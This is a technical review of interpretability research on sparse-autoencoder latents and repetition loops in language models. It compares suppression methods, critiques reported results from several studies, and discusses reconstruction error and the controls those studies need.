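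Comparing layers could help distinguish copying from a push towards certain words. Amplifying a late-layer latent may cause repetition just by promoting a word, as with the latent for "hair". Early-layer latents rarely have much direct effect on the output, so if amplifying one reliably started loops at a moderate coefficient, the effect would probably have to pass through the later layers that do the copying. Plotting the results for random directions of the same size as well would show at which layers any change of that size easily disrupts the model.

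The Qwen team's result is the better evidence that a direction involved in looping can also start a loop, because its latents have an independent link to natural loops. Yao and colleagues provide more detail, with figures for three model families and a control group, while the Qwen team tested only one model. But Yao and colleagues chose their latents by the outcome they were testing. They could obtain the same kind of evidence as the Qwen team by recording how active their latents are in natural loops and repeating the amplification with only the active ones.

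## Suppressing a latent to stop a loop

Amplifying a latent can show that its direction can start a loop, but not that loops arising without steering depend on that latent. Suppression tests this, because if a loop depends on the latent, reducing the latent's contribution should stop the loop or keep it from forming.

### Three ways to suppress a latent

Researchers use the word "suppress" for at least three operations:

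- Clamping sets the latent's activation to a low value $v$: $h' = h + (v - f_i(h))\,d_i$.
- Subtraction takes away a fixed multiple of the decoder direction, whatever the latent's activation: $h' = h - \lambda d_i$. This is the steering formula with a negative coefficient.
- Projection removes everything in the vector that lies along the direction. If the direction has length one, $h' = h - (h\cdot d_i)\,d_i$.

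The made-up vector from the introduction of the SAE, $h=(2.3,\,1.5)$, shows how the operations differ. The latent to suppress has direction $d=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and activation 2, and another latent has direction $(1,\,0)$ and activation 1. On a second token, with $h=(1,\,0)$, only the other latent is active. For each operation, the table shows $h'\cdot d$, the component of the resulting vector $h'$ along the suppressed direction.

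| Operation | Token where the latent is active | Token where it is inactive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 0.60 |
| Clamping to 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Subtraction with $\lambda=3$ | −0.42 | −2.40 |
| Projection | 0 | 0 |

Clamping changes almost nothing where the latent is inactive. Where the latent is active, 0.59 remains along its direction, because the other latent points partly the same way and clamping changes neither that other latent nor the reconstruction error. Subtraction shifts the activation at every token by the same amount, including tokens with nothing to suppress. Projection needs no coefficient, but it also removes what other latents contribute along the direction.

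The names vary between papers. In *Qwen-Scope*, "directional ablation" means subtraction, while other researchers use the term for projection.

### Why Yao and colleagues chose 0.01

Yao and colleagues suppress their latents by setting the activation to 0.01. Farrell and colleagues (2024), who used SAE latents to make models forget knowledge, found that zero was ineffective and negative values were necessary. Yao and colleagues respond that negative values suit the removal of dangerous knowledge, while a small positive value reduces repetition and lets the model keep what it knows.

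They report no results for zero or negative values, so their experiments don't show whether a negative value would have stopped more loops or done more damage. The value 0.01 is so small that it amounts to switching the latent off. It must refer to the activation, although the main text describes reducing the "steering coefficient", because adding 0.01 times a direction of length one to the residual stream would leave the model practically unchanged.

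Clamping can only affect text on which the selected latents are active. Yao and colleagues don't report how active their latents were in the unsteered answers, so a small effect could mean either that the latents don't matter for repetition or that they were inactive.

### Large drops only where answers were repetitive

The suppression experiment used the same latents, layers and questions as the amplification experiment. The table shows repeat scores for enumeration questions as Yao and colleagues suppressed a growing share of the selected latents, starting with the most influential.

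| Model and layer | Unsteered | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 11 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 24 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 24 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 29 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

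GPT-2 small, which had the most repetitive answers, improved the most. Suppressing all the selected latents had little effect on the other two question sets, lowering the score by at most 0.02 on academic questions and 0.03 on Natural Questions.

Yao and colleagues conclude that suppression only helps if the answers are already repetitive. The scores support this, since the enumeration answers score 0.18 to 0.25 after suppression, and the unsteered answers to the other questions already score 0.15 to 0.25. Ordinary text always repeats some words, so these scores have little room to fall.

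However, Yao and colleagues amplified random latents for comparison but didn't suppress any, so the experiment lacks a control. Suppressing unrelated latents can also make text less repetitive. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed their control sets in Qwen3-1.7B, lexical diversity ranged from 0.30 to 1.17 times its normal value. If the repeat score is one minus diversity, a ratio of 1.17 would lower a score of 0.37 to 0.26. They steered much more strongly than clamping does, so the effect might be smaller here, but checking that would require a control.

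Two values in the table are higher than the unsteered score. In layer 29 of Llama, the rise is only 0.01, but suppressing the top 10 percent of latents in layer 24 of Gemma raised the score from 0.29 to 0.36. The larger rise may be a typo or chance. If it is chance, some of the smaller drops could be too.

### Comparison with ordinary decoding methods

Changing the decoding rule is a simpler way to reduce repetition. Yao and colleagues compared suppression to greedy decoding, beam search, top-p sampling and top-k sampling, which draws only from the $k$ most probable tokens. The table shows the repeat scores.

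| Questions | Model | Greedy | Beam | Top-k | Top-p | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | Gemma 2 2B | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Enumeration | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Enumeration | GPT-2 small | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Academic | Gemma 2 2B | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Academic | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
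| Academic | GPT-2 small | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Natural | Gemma 2 2B | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Natural | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Natural | GPT-2 small | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Suppression has the lowest score in seven of the nine rows, ties with top-k sampling in one and loses to top-p sampling in one. Yao and colleagues measure their reported reductions from the worst decoding method in each row, usually beam search, which makes the benefit of suppression look larger than it is. For Gemma on enumeration questions, they report a reduction of 0.18, but suppression scores only 0.01 lower than either sampling method. Compared with the best alternative in each row, suppression lowers the score by about 0.04 on average.

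On enumeration questions, where loops are the main problem, sampling does nearly as well as suppressing a latent in Gemma and equally well in GPT-2 small, and it needs no SAE or search for latents. Suppression improves more on sampling on the academic questions (0.10 against 0.16 and 0.17 for Gemma), but greedy answers to these questions weren't very repetitive to begin with.

### Why the two sets of suppression scores disagree

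Gemma's scores under suppression are lower in the decoding comparison than in the earlier results. On enumeration questions, the earlier scores were 0.25 and 0.20 in its two layers, and the score in the decoding comparison is 0.13. On academic questions, the earlier scores were 0.20 and 0.24, and the later one is 0.10. Yao and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The comparison may have used suppression at both layers at once, since it gives only one score per model. This could explain the scores on enumeration questions, where adding the drops from suppressing each layer alone would bring Gemma to about 0.17 and Llama to about 0.10, close to the reported 0.13. On academic questions, those drops add up to 0.03 or less in every model, but the suppressed scores are 0.10 to 0.12 below greedy decoding. For joint suppression to explain that gap, the layers would have to compensate for each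 other when only one is suppressed.

Another possibility is that the comparison combines suppression with sampling. The greedy scores are close to the unsteered scores in the earlier experiment, which suggests that that experiment's baseline used greedy decoding. But Yao and colleagues print three different answers that GPT-2 small gave to the same question with the same latents suppressed. Greedy decoding would have produced the same answer each time, so at least some of the text generated under suppression was sampled. If the suppression scores in the comparison also came from sampled text, sampling would account for much of the improvement over greedy decoding.

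This objection applies less to the earlier experiment. In layer 9 of GPT-2 small, amplifying control latents left the score at 0.37, and suppressing a few latents lowered it only slightly. If only the steered runs had used sampling, both scores should have dropped sharply. The fall from 0.37 to 0.19 is therefore better evidence for suppression than the 0.13 in the comparison.

Sampling can't fully explain the results either, because Llama's repeat scores on academic questions are 0.36 and 0.35 with sampling but 0.11 with suppression. The sampling scores are puzzling, since sampling normally makes text less repetitive than greedy decoding, which scored 0.21. The answers may have differed in length, and longer texts have higher repeat scores. To settle this, researchers could run every decoding method with and without suppression, on the same questions and with the same answer length.

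### Why perplexity is a weak check on quality

Suppression could also lower the repeat score by making the text worse, for example by replacing loops with nonsense. Yao and colleagues used perplexity to check for this. For a text of $T$ tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(x_t)\Bigr),$$

where $P(x_t)$ is the probability that a model gives to token $x_t$ after the preceding text. Lower values mean that the text is less surprising, which often goes with fluent writing.

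Loops make perplexity a misleading measure of quality. If every token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. If the answer starts to loop after 20 tokens and each of the other 80 has a probability of 0.99, the perplexity falls to 1.6, even though the answer is far worse. Removing the loop would then raise perplexity even if the new text were excellent.

Gemma's perplexity on enumeration questions rose from 8.53 with greedy decoding to 17.23 with suppression. This could mean that the loops disappeared, that the text got worse, or both. Top-p sampling had almost the same perplexity, 16.74, and almost the same repeat score, so the rise alone doesn't show that suppression damaged the text more than sampling did. For GPT-2 small on Natural Questions, perplexity tripled from 7.41 to 22.51, while the repeat score fell only from 0.18 to 0.14. There was little repetition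 to remove, so sampling or worse text is a more likely cause of the rise than the removal of loops.

In Llama, perplexity fell by 20 to 38 percent on all three question sets compared with greedy decoding. Gemma's fell from 54.14 to 8.84 on academic questions, although Yao and colleagues write that it "even increased", perhaps meaning that it improved. A change in perplexity doesn't prove that the text got better or worse.

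Perplexity is more useful for finding damage that isn't repetitive. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three latents together, they got recipes full of invented codes, and their loop detector flagged few of the texts. But the average negative log probability per token (the logarithm of perplexity) was 4.4 times its normal value. A study of suppression needs to measure repetition, perplexity and whether the answers are correct. Yao and colleagues could have tested correctness by grading answers to short academic questions.

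### What the suppressed answers look like

Yao and colleagues instead examined a few answers by hand. In one case study, they suppressed ten name-related latents in layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, then asked the model for as many names starting with "A" as possible. The question gave Alice, Ann and Andrew as examples. Without suppression, the model wrote "Arthur, Adam, Alan, Alex, Anthony, Andrew" and kept repeating this list. With suppression, it added "Anna" and then wrote a request for the reader to send more names.

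The repeat score fell from 0.62 to 0.13, so suppression stopped the loop. But the looping answer contained five names that weren't in the question, and the answer with suppression contained one. Yao and colleagues conclude that answer quality was unaffected, which is hard to reconcile with this example. Suppressing latents for names may have made the model less inclined to write names, leaving it fewer to repeat. For the other two questions, about the Golden Gate Bridge and a theorem in calculus, the unsteered answers didn't loop and the scores changed by about 0.02.

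A similar shift appears in GPT-2 small. When asked for famous English songs, the unsteered model ended up listing "The Godfather" repeatedly. After suppression, one of the three answers was mostly prose about two entries instead of a list. The other two named more songs but attributed "Gone With the Wind" to Eminem and made other errors. A less repetitive answer can therefore be just as wrong, but these errors aren't evidence that suppression damaged the model, because the unsteered answer was also unreliable.

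To test whether clamping removes knowledge, Yao and colleagues suppressed six latents related to Rome and the Vatican and asked the model where the Vatican is. It still answered correctly that the Vatican is in Rome, on the west bank of the Tiber. This agrees with their argument for using 0.01, but they asked only one question, and the model may have drawn the answer from latents that remained active.

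### Suppressing latents found in natural loops

*Qwen-Scope* bears more directly on whether ordinary loops need a latent, because the Qwen team found its latents in loops that arose without steering. The team suppressed these latents by subtraction on samples where Qwen3-8B tended to loop, and the share of looping responses fell below the baseline consistently across layers. The team plots the results but gives no numbers in its description.

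Strongly amplifying a latent can damage the output and cause a loop, whatever the latent represents. Such damage would not be expected to make natural loops rarer, so this result is evidence that the latent's effect on loops is not just damage. Damage could still reduce loops by making the text garbled instead of repetitive, so the test needs a control with unrelated latents and a check on answer quality. The description of the experiment includes neither.

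If researchers select prompts because a model looped on them once, some of those loops will have happened by chance, and a second run will contain fewer loops even without suppression. A fair baseline is therefore a fresh unsteered run on the same prompts.

Preventing a loop is also different from breaking one. In a made-up case, the repeating token's logit is 1 higher than the best alternative's after two copies and 8 higher after ten. If suppression lowers that logit by 4, starting after two copies prevents the loop, but after ten copies the token still leads by 4 and the loop continues. A latent could therefore matter for starting loops yet appear to have no effect in a test that starts suppression too late.

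The Qwen team timed its intervention more precisely when it tried to prevent unwanted switches to Chinese. It subtracted the direction of a Chinese-language latent at the last layer, only on the token just before the switch. Even this made switches rarer, and larger coefficients worked better. Researchers could do the same for loops by suppressing a repetition latent only around the start of the first repeated passage, and then at later points, to find out how late the loop can still be prevented.

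To reduce unwanted language switches, the team also trained models with a loss penalty that applied whenever a language's latent rose above its usual value on text in another language. In one setting, this cut the share of Qwen3-1.7B responses with unwanted Chinese from 0.81 to 0.22 percent. The penalty does not apply to Chinese text, so the model can still use the latent when it is meant to write Chinese.

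The team did not use this method on repetition latents because benign repetition activates them too. Suppressing a latent while the model generates text could also impair benign repetition, although only while the suppression lasts. A simple test would be to ask the model to quote a passage exactly, with and without suppression, and count the errors. None of the four questions in the case studies by Yao and colleagues requires copying.

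### Latents that back one another up

A latent can contribute to a loop even if suppressing it alone doesn't stop the loop, so testing latents one at a time can miss it. Suppose three latents each add 3 to the logit of the repeating token, and without them the best alternative would lead by 5. With all three active, the repeating token leads by 4, and greedy decoding continues the loop. Suppressing any one latent reduces the lead to 1, so the loop continues. Suppressing two puts the alternative ahead by 2, and the loop stops.

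The suppression scores for enumeration questions fit this pattern. Averaged over the six layers, the most influential 10 percent of the latents account for less than a tenth of the total drop, or about a quarter if the odd 0.36 score for Gemma is excluded, compared with just over half of the total rise in the amplification experiment. Most of the drop came as the share of suppressed latents increased from 20 to 50 percent. However, Yao and colleagues ranked the latents by influence, and a latent that has a strong effect when amplified may be inactive in ordinary answers. Clamping it would then do nothing, even if no other latents were acting as backups.

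Backup also makes it risky to judge the safety of suppression one latent at a time. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three latents in Qwen3-1.7B, related to philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. At a coefficient of −500, suppressing any one of them left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact, but suppressing all three produced the invented codes. The researchers suggest that the model can make up for one suppressed latent with the other two.

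Some of the difference comes from the size of the push. The sum of the three directions is 1.91 times as long as one of them, so the joint push has a length of about 955 instead of 500. To allow for this, the researchers also suppressed the philosophy latent alone at −1000. The codes appeared in 1 of 90 texts, compared with 7 of 72 for the joint push. The 95 percent confidence intervals (0.2 to 6.0 percent and 4.8 to 18.7 percent) overlap slightly, so this comparison alone is only moderate evidence that the combination matters beyond its size.

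In Gemma 2 2B, the loop detector flagged 44.4 percent of the texts on everyday tasks when three latents were suppressed together at −400, and none when one of them was suppressed alone. The joint push was again larger, by a factor of about 1.7.

None of these latents relates to loops, but repetition latents could behave in the same way. To measure backup, researchers could suppress each of $n$ latents alone, then all of them together, and calculate

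$$B = D_{\text{all}} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i,$$

where $D$ is the drop in the share of looping responses. A clearly positive $B$ would mean that the latents back one another up. In the made-up example above, every $D_i$ is 0 and $D_{\text{all}}$ is 1, so $B$ is 1. The same calculation with the share of wrong or broken answers on ordinary tasks would show whether joint suppression also does damage that the single tests miss.

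Clamping is probably safer for such a test because it removes only what the active latents contribute, whereas subtracting many directions adds up to a large change to the activations at every token. Clamping can still fail to stop the loop if later layers, or latents outside the selected set, supply the signal that keeps it going.

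## What the autoencoder leaves out, and what that does to the causal claims

An SAE reproduces an activation only approximately, and the part it misses, the reconstruction error, also affects the next token. A loop can therefore continue after suppressing a latent, because part of the loop's signal is in this error. How to interpret a suppression result depends on whether the experiment kept the error or discarded it.

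### Edits that keep the error and edits that drop it

Any activation $h$ is the sum of its reconstruction $\hat h$ and the error $e$.

Suppose a researcher wants to change the latent activations from $f_i$ to $f'_i$. One option is to change only what the latents contribute:

$$h'_{\text{keep}} = h + \sum_i (f'_i - f_i)\,d_i.$$

The other is to rebuild the activation from the edited latents and pass the result to the later layers:

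$$h'_{\text{drop}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f'_i\,d_i.$$

The two results differ by exactly $e$. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, the second option mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of losing the error. If the researcher edits nothing, the first option returns $h$ and the model's output stays the same, while the second returns $\hat h$, which can change the output.

Steering adds a multiple of a decoder direction to the true activation, so it keeps the error. Projection also keeps it, except for the part that lies along the direction. Clamping can keep or drop the error. The formula in the previous section keeps it, but a program that encodes the activation, sets one latent to a low value and decodes the result drops it. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) deliberately feeds only the reconstruction into the rest of the model and calls this setup an SAE-based proxy.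 Editing a latent in such a proxy shows how the proxy behaves, but the original model may behave differently.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. The activation is $h=(3,\,4,\,1)$. The dictionary has two latents, which point along the first two axes with activations 2.5 and 4, and its offset is zero. The reconstruction is $(2.5,\,4,\,0)$, so the error is $(0.5,\,0,\,1)$. The later layers compute a "repeat" score as the dot product of the activation with $(1,\,0,\,1)$.

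| Operation | Activation passed on | Repeat score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4, 1) | 4 |
| Replace the activation with its reconstruction | (2.5, 4, 0) | 2.5 |
| Remove latent 1 and keep the error | (0.5, 4, 1) | 1.5 |
| Remove latent 1 and drop the error | (0, 4, 0) | 0 |
| Remove the whole first component | (0, 4, 1) | 1 |

If a researcher removes latent 1 and also drops the error, the score falls from 4 to 0. Latent 1 accounts for only 2.5 of that drop, and the lost error accounts for the other 1.5. A researcher who overlooks this may wrongly conclude that latent 1 carries the entire signal. If the researcher keeps the error, a score of 1.5 remains. Of this, 0.5 is left because the SAE underestimates the activation along latent 1's own direction, and projection would remove that part too. The other 1 lies along a direction that the dictionary lacks, so no edit to a latent can remove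 it.

Under greedy decoding, the difference can decide whether a loop stops. Suppose the score is the repeating token's logit. If the best alternative token has a logit of 3, replacing the activation with its reconstruction ends the loop without changing any latent. If the alternative's logit is 1.2, removing latent 1 ends the loop only if the reconstruction error is also removed.

### Which claims depend on the reconstruction

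Amplification can show that pushing along a direction makes a model loop, even if the SAE reconstructs activations poorly, because the vector is added to the model's true activation. The SAE only supplies candidate directions in this test, so the result would be just as valid if the direction came from another method.

Reconstruction matters more for the claim that a latent causes natural loops, and most of all for the claim that a set of latents is the whole cause. In the example above, latent 1 supplies 2.5 of the score of 4, or 62.5 percent, and the error supplies the rest. Unless researchers measure the error's share, they can't tell how much of the loop their latents explain. Negative results have the same weakness. If a loop continues after a latent is suppressed, the model may still be using that latent's direction, with enough of the signal coming from the error to sustain the loop.

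Keeping the error doesn't remove every difficulty. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which an edit changed a model's answer through a route the model didn't normally use. The edited direction combined a component that tracked the concept but had no effect on the output with a normally dormant component that did affect the output.

The same thing could happen with a repetition latent. In a made-up case, an activation has two entries. The first rises during loops, but later layers ignore it. The second raises the repeating token's logit by its own value. The activation is $(0,\,0)$ in normal text and $(5,\,0)$ in a natural loop. A latent with direction $(1,\,1)$ reconstructs $(5,\,0)$ best when it has a value of 2.5, which gives a reconstruction of $(2.5,\,2.5)$ and an error of $(2.5,\,-2.5)$.

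This latent would pass all the usual tests:

- It is active in loops and inactive in normal text.
- Steering with a coefficient of 2 raises the repeating token's logit by 2.
- Clamping it to zero while keeping the error gives $(2.5,\,-2.5)$, which lowers the logit by 2.5 and could stop a loop.

But the natural loop doesn't use this route, because the second entry is zero until the researcher intervenes. The latent adds 2.5 to the logit and the error subtracts 2.5, so the two cancel. Measuring both contributions would reveal the problem, as would checking whether the second entry ever reaches −2.5 in ordinary text.

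The Qwen team amplified and suppressed latents by adding a vector to the true activation, so its experiments kept the reconstruction error. This objection therefore doesn't apply to the finding that loops became more or less common. But the experiments don't show what share of the signal for a natural loop passes through the latents.

Yao and colleagues also add their steering vector to the true activation. For suppression, they write only that they set the activation to 0.01, which fits either form of clamping. They published their code, so readers can check which form it uses.

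Their scores offer a partial check. Losing the error should have roughly the same effect however many latents are suppressed, so that effect should appear in full at the smallest dose. On enumeration questions in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the smallest dose accounts for only 0.04 of the total fall of 0.18. If the effects of losing the error and suppressing latents are additive, the lost error could explain no more than about 0.04. In layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, the score fell at the smallest dose and then hardly changed. A lost error would produce this pattern, but so would a single influential latent or chance.

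### What the error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the reconstruction error has a good deal of structure, so losing it might do more harm than losing small random noise would. They examined SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B from the same releases that Yao and colleagues used. They recorded about 247,000 activations, fitted linear functions to predict the error from the activation, and tested them on held-out activations.

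Between 70 and 95 percent of the variance in the error's squared length could be predicted this way. For the error vector itself, the figure ranged from 15 to 72 percent, depending on the SAE. Engels and colleagues take this to mean that the SAE mostly fails to learn some large groups of directions. If part of a loop signal lay along such directions, a search through the latents would miss that part, however many looping texts the researchers collected.

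A larger dictionary might not solve this. Small and large SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens badly. In the middle layers, increasing the dictionary size while keeping the number of active latents fixed left the part of the error that the linear functions couldn't predict about the same size. Engels and colleagues also tried a more powerful encoder with the same decoder directions. It reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3 to 5 percent and left the unpredictable part almost unchanged.

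They then trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the unpredictable part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the predictable part, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. So the unpredictable part seems to contain fewer concepts that a better SAE could learn. It still contributes to the model's performance, since leaving out either part raised the prediction loss roughly in proportion to that part's size.

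These results may not transfer fully to the late layers where Yao and colleagues searched, because the tests of dictionary size focused on middle layers and the error's length became much harder to predict in the last few layers.

Researchers have disagreed about whether SAE errors are unusually harmful. According to Engels and colleagues, a 2024 study found that replacing an activation with its reconstruction damaged predictions more than a random change of the same size. In follow-up studies, this gap disappeared when the comparison used a change along the difference between two real activations. A model may be more sensitive to directions along which its activations normally vary. Differences between real activations are therefore a stricter control for loop studies than random directions.

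### Treating the error as part of the circuit

Some researchers include the error in their account of how a model works. Marks and colleagues introduced this approach with sparse feature circuits, a method that looks for the latents that produce a given behaviour. It represents each activation by its latents plus an "error node" that contains whatever the SAE missed, so inserting an SAE doesn't change the model's output until someone edits a node. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) follows the same procedure.

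To measure a node's effect, researchers run the model on two contrasting inputs, copy the node's value from one run into the other, and record how much the output changes. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, about 10,700 to 31,100 latents per example activated differently on the two inputs. Many of them probably matter little, but these candidates far outnumber the dozen or so latents that Yao and colleagues list for each layer and question set.

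*What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a preliminary study of Gemma 2 2B, used this method to examine subject-verb agreement. After "The girls that the assistants hate", for example, the model has to choose a plural verb to match "girls". The study replaced each error node in the residual stream with its average value, which removes information about the specific sentence. This destroyed the model's performance. Removing the errors of the attention and feed-forward outputs did much less damage.

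Restoring a small group of latents in somewhat later layers fully recovered the performance. One explanation is that a layer's error contains an unfinished form of a concept that has its own latent in a later layer's dictionary. In the agreement circuit, for example, an important error node in layer 17 fed directly into a latent for plural subjects in layer 18.

A copying signal could travel in the same way. If it were in the autoencoder's error at layer 22 and became a latent only at layer 24, suppressing the latents at layer 22 would not stop the loop, and a search limited to that layer would miss the signal.

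The evidence for this is still limited. The study covers one grammatical task and doesn't confirm the explanation with a direct test. Linear probes trained on the error to see what information it contained gave inconclusive results.

The study also reveals a problem with measuring how much of a behaviour a set of nodes explains. The usual measure is

$$F=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

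where $m$ is a score for the behaviour, such as the difference between two logits. $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the selected nodes intact, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node replaced by its average. If the full model barely shows the behaviour, the denominator is close to zero and $F$ can take extreme values. With $m(M)=1.1$, $m(\varnothing)=1$ and $m(C)=2$, it is 10, although 1 is supposed to mean a complete explanation.

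For a circuit of about 1,000 nodes, $F$ averaged 0.833 over all 50,538 examples but only 0.526 over the 16,433 on which the model was confident. Prompts on which the model hardly loops could distort the result of a loop study in the same way.

### A small error doesn't guarantee the right latents

Researchers often measure reconstruction quality by explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well this measure predicts whether the latents are correct. The study generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, trained four types of SAE on them and counted how many directions each SAE found.

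When all directions were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the directions. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, counting a direction as found if the cosine similarity exceeded 0.8. TopK found 99.9 percent. When some directions were much more common than others, all four designs explained 71 percent of the variance. TopK found 43 percent of the directions and the others found 7 to 9 percent, mostly the strongly activated ones.

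The second case is closer to natural text and less favorable to repetition latents. Endless loops are rare, so giving them their own latent does little to reduce an SAE's training loss. Copying in general is more common, which may help explain why the Qwen latents respond to it. The Qwen dictionaries use TopK, which has an advantage in these tests, but only with a suitable number of active latents, $K$. Lamsiyah and colleagues report another artificial test in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4 to 23.4 percent when $K$ rose from 20 to 50.

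An SAE that can use too few latents per token may also learn mixed directions. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compared trained SAEs with an SAE that contained the true directions of an artificial data set. When the SAEs could use fewer latents per token than the data required, the trained SAE had the smaller reconstruction error because it mixed directions that tended to occur together. Names and repetition often occur together in lists, for example, so a latent for names could contain part of a repetition direction. Steering with that latent might then cause loops even though it is labeled as a latent for names.

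An SAE can also get the relative strengths of concepts wrong. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an example in which three concepts have true activations of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The SAE recovers 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the weakest concept appears to be the strongest. Current designs shrink activations less, but Engels and colleagues still found that reconstructions for the Gemma 2 models were about 10 percent shorter than the true activations. If a repetition latent shrank more than others, a search that ranked latents by their increase during a loop might place it too low.

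Another common measure compares the model's prediction loss in three conditions. In one, the model runs normally. In the others, its activation is replaced with the reconstruction or with zeros. The score is

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{normal}}}.$$

The loss-recovered score can stay high even when the reconstruction breaks a loop. Suppose the repeating token has a probability of 0.99 in a normal run and 0.6 with the reconstruction, so the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.51. If the loss is 12 when zeros replace the activations, the score is still 96 percent. Yet under sampling, a loop that continues with probability 0.6 at each step would usually end within a few steps.

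### Reconstruction quality on looping text

All of this would be easier to judge if the repetition studies reported how well their SAEs reconstruct loops. Yao and colleagues name the dictionaries they used, but their measures (repeat score, entropy and perplexity) all describe the generated text. *Qwen-Scope*'s account of SAE training gives the width and sparsity of each dictionary and reports that almost none have many dead latents, but it gives no reconstruction error for either loops or ordinary text.

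There is reason to expect a larger reconstruction error on loops. Lieberum and colleagues found that tokens near the start of a text are easier to reconstruct, which is why Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 positions of each text. Loops often run much longer than 200 tokens.

The SAE may also have been trained on a different version of the model from the one that produced the loops. Except for Qwen3.5-27B, the Qwen team trained its SAEs on base models, which have learned only to continue text. The looping examples for Qwen3-8B include replies to users' instructions, so they probably come from the instruction-tuned version. Tuning changes the model's activations, and any change along a direction missing from the SAE's dictionary ends up in the error.

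In the worked example, suppose tuning adds 1 to the third entry of the activation. The activation becomes $(3,\,4,\,2)$ and the repeat score rises to 5. The latent activations stay the same, so the change can't be detected from them. Latent 1 still has an activation of 2.5, but its share of the score falls from 62.5 to 50 percent.

It's unclear how large this effect is. The interpretability researcher Taras Kutsyk wrote in a forum comment that previous work had indicated that SAEs don't transfer to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2B, but this was a passing remark about a different model, with no measurements. The Qwen results suggest at least some transfer, since the latents responded to loops and steering them changed how often loops occurred. A decoder direction can remain useful even if the full dictionary reconstructs the tuned model's activations poorly. The problem probably doesn't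 affect Yao and colleagues, who name the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B in their paper.

The Qwen team also removed activations with extremely large norms from the training data because they made training unstable. These outliers were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, particularly on the first token of a text. There is no reason to expect an SAE trained without such activations to reconstruct them well.

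This would matter for loops if repeated tokens also produced extreme activations. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) examines why models asked to repeat a single word often drift into unrelated text. It traces the failure to attention sinks, a normal pattern in which the first token of a text receives disproportionate attention. Long repetitions disrupt the circuit that produces this pattern.

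Both findings involve the first token, so repeated tokens might resemble first tokens and have extremely large activations too, but this inference is untested. The abstract by Yona and colleagues describes an effect on attention and doesn't mention the size of activations. The failure they describe is also the opposite of a loop, since the model stops repeating when it should continue. If the inference is correct, it probably matters more for long token-level loops than for repeated phrases or sentences.

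Steering would be affected too, because a push that is strong for a normal activation barely changes one with an extremely large norm. A latent could then appear to have no effect on a loop just because the push was too small.

Researchers could test this inference by plotting the activation norm at each position in loops with periods of 1, 3 and 14 tokens, with the first token of each text as a reference. They could then count how many tokens exceed the cut-off that the Qwen team used in training.

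### Controls that a loop study should report

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for claims that a latent plays a role in a model's mechanism. They rate changes in behaviour without adequate controls as weak evidence and a targeted edit with the predicted effect as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence requires controls for reconstruction error and tests of alternative pathways. For repetition latents, the following checks would cover most of these requirements:

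- The reconstruction error on loops, on ordinary text and on passages that the model copied on request, measured on the same version of the model as the steering experiments. For a tuned model, the same texts should also go through the base model, so that readers can see how much of the error comes from the mismatch.
- The exact formula for each edit, including whether it keeps the error.
- A run that inserts the SAE, keeps the error and changes no latent. The output should be identical to that of the untouched model, apart from rounding, and any other result points to a mistake in the code.
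- A run that replaces the activation with its reconstruction and changes no latent. If loops become rarer, the lost error affects them, and any experiment that drops it needs this run as its baseline.
- An edit of the same size that uses unrelated latents, and another that uses the difference between two real activations.
- A check that edited activations stay within the range found in ordinary text. One way to do this is to set a latent to a value that it takes in a normal passage, instead of choosing a coefficient.

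A further experiment would measure the error's own contribution to loops. The researchers would take a looping text and a normal text that contains the same target token. They would record the error at that token in both texts, then run the model on the looping text with the error from the normal text. Let $m$ be the logit of the token that continues the loop minus the logit of the best alternative. The error's effect is then

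$$E = m(\text{loop text}) - m(\text{loop text, with the error from normal text}).$$

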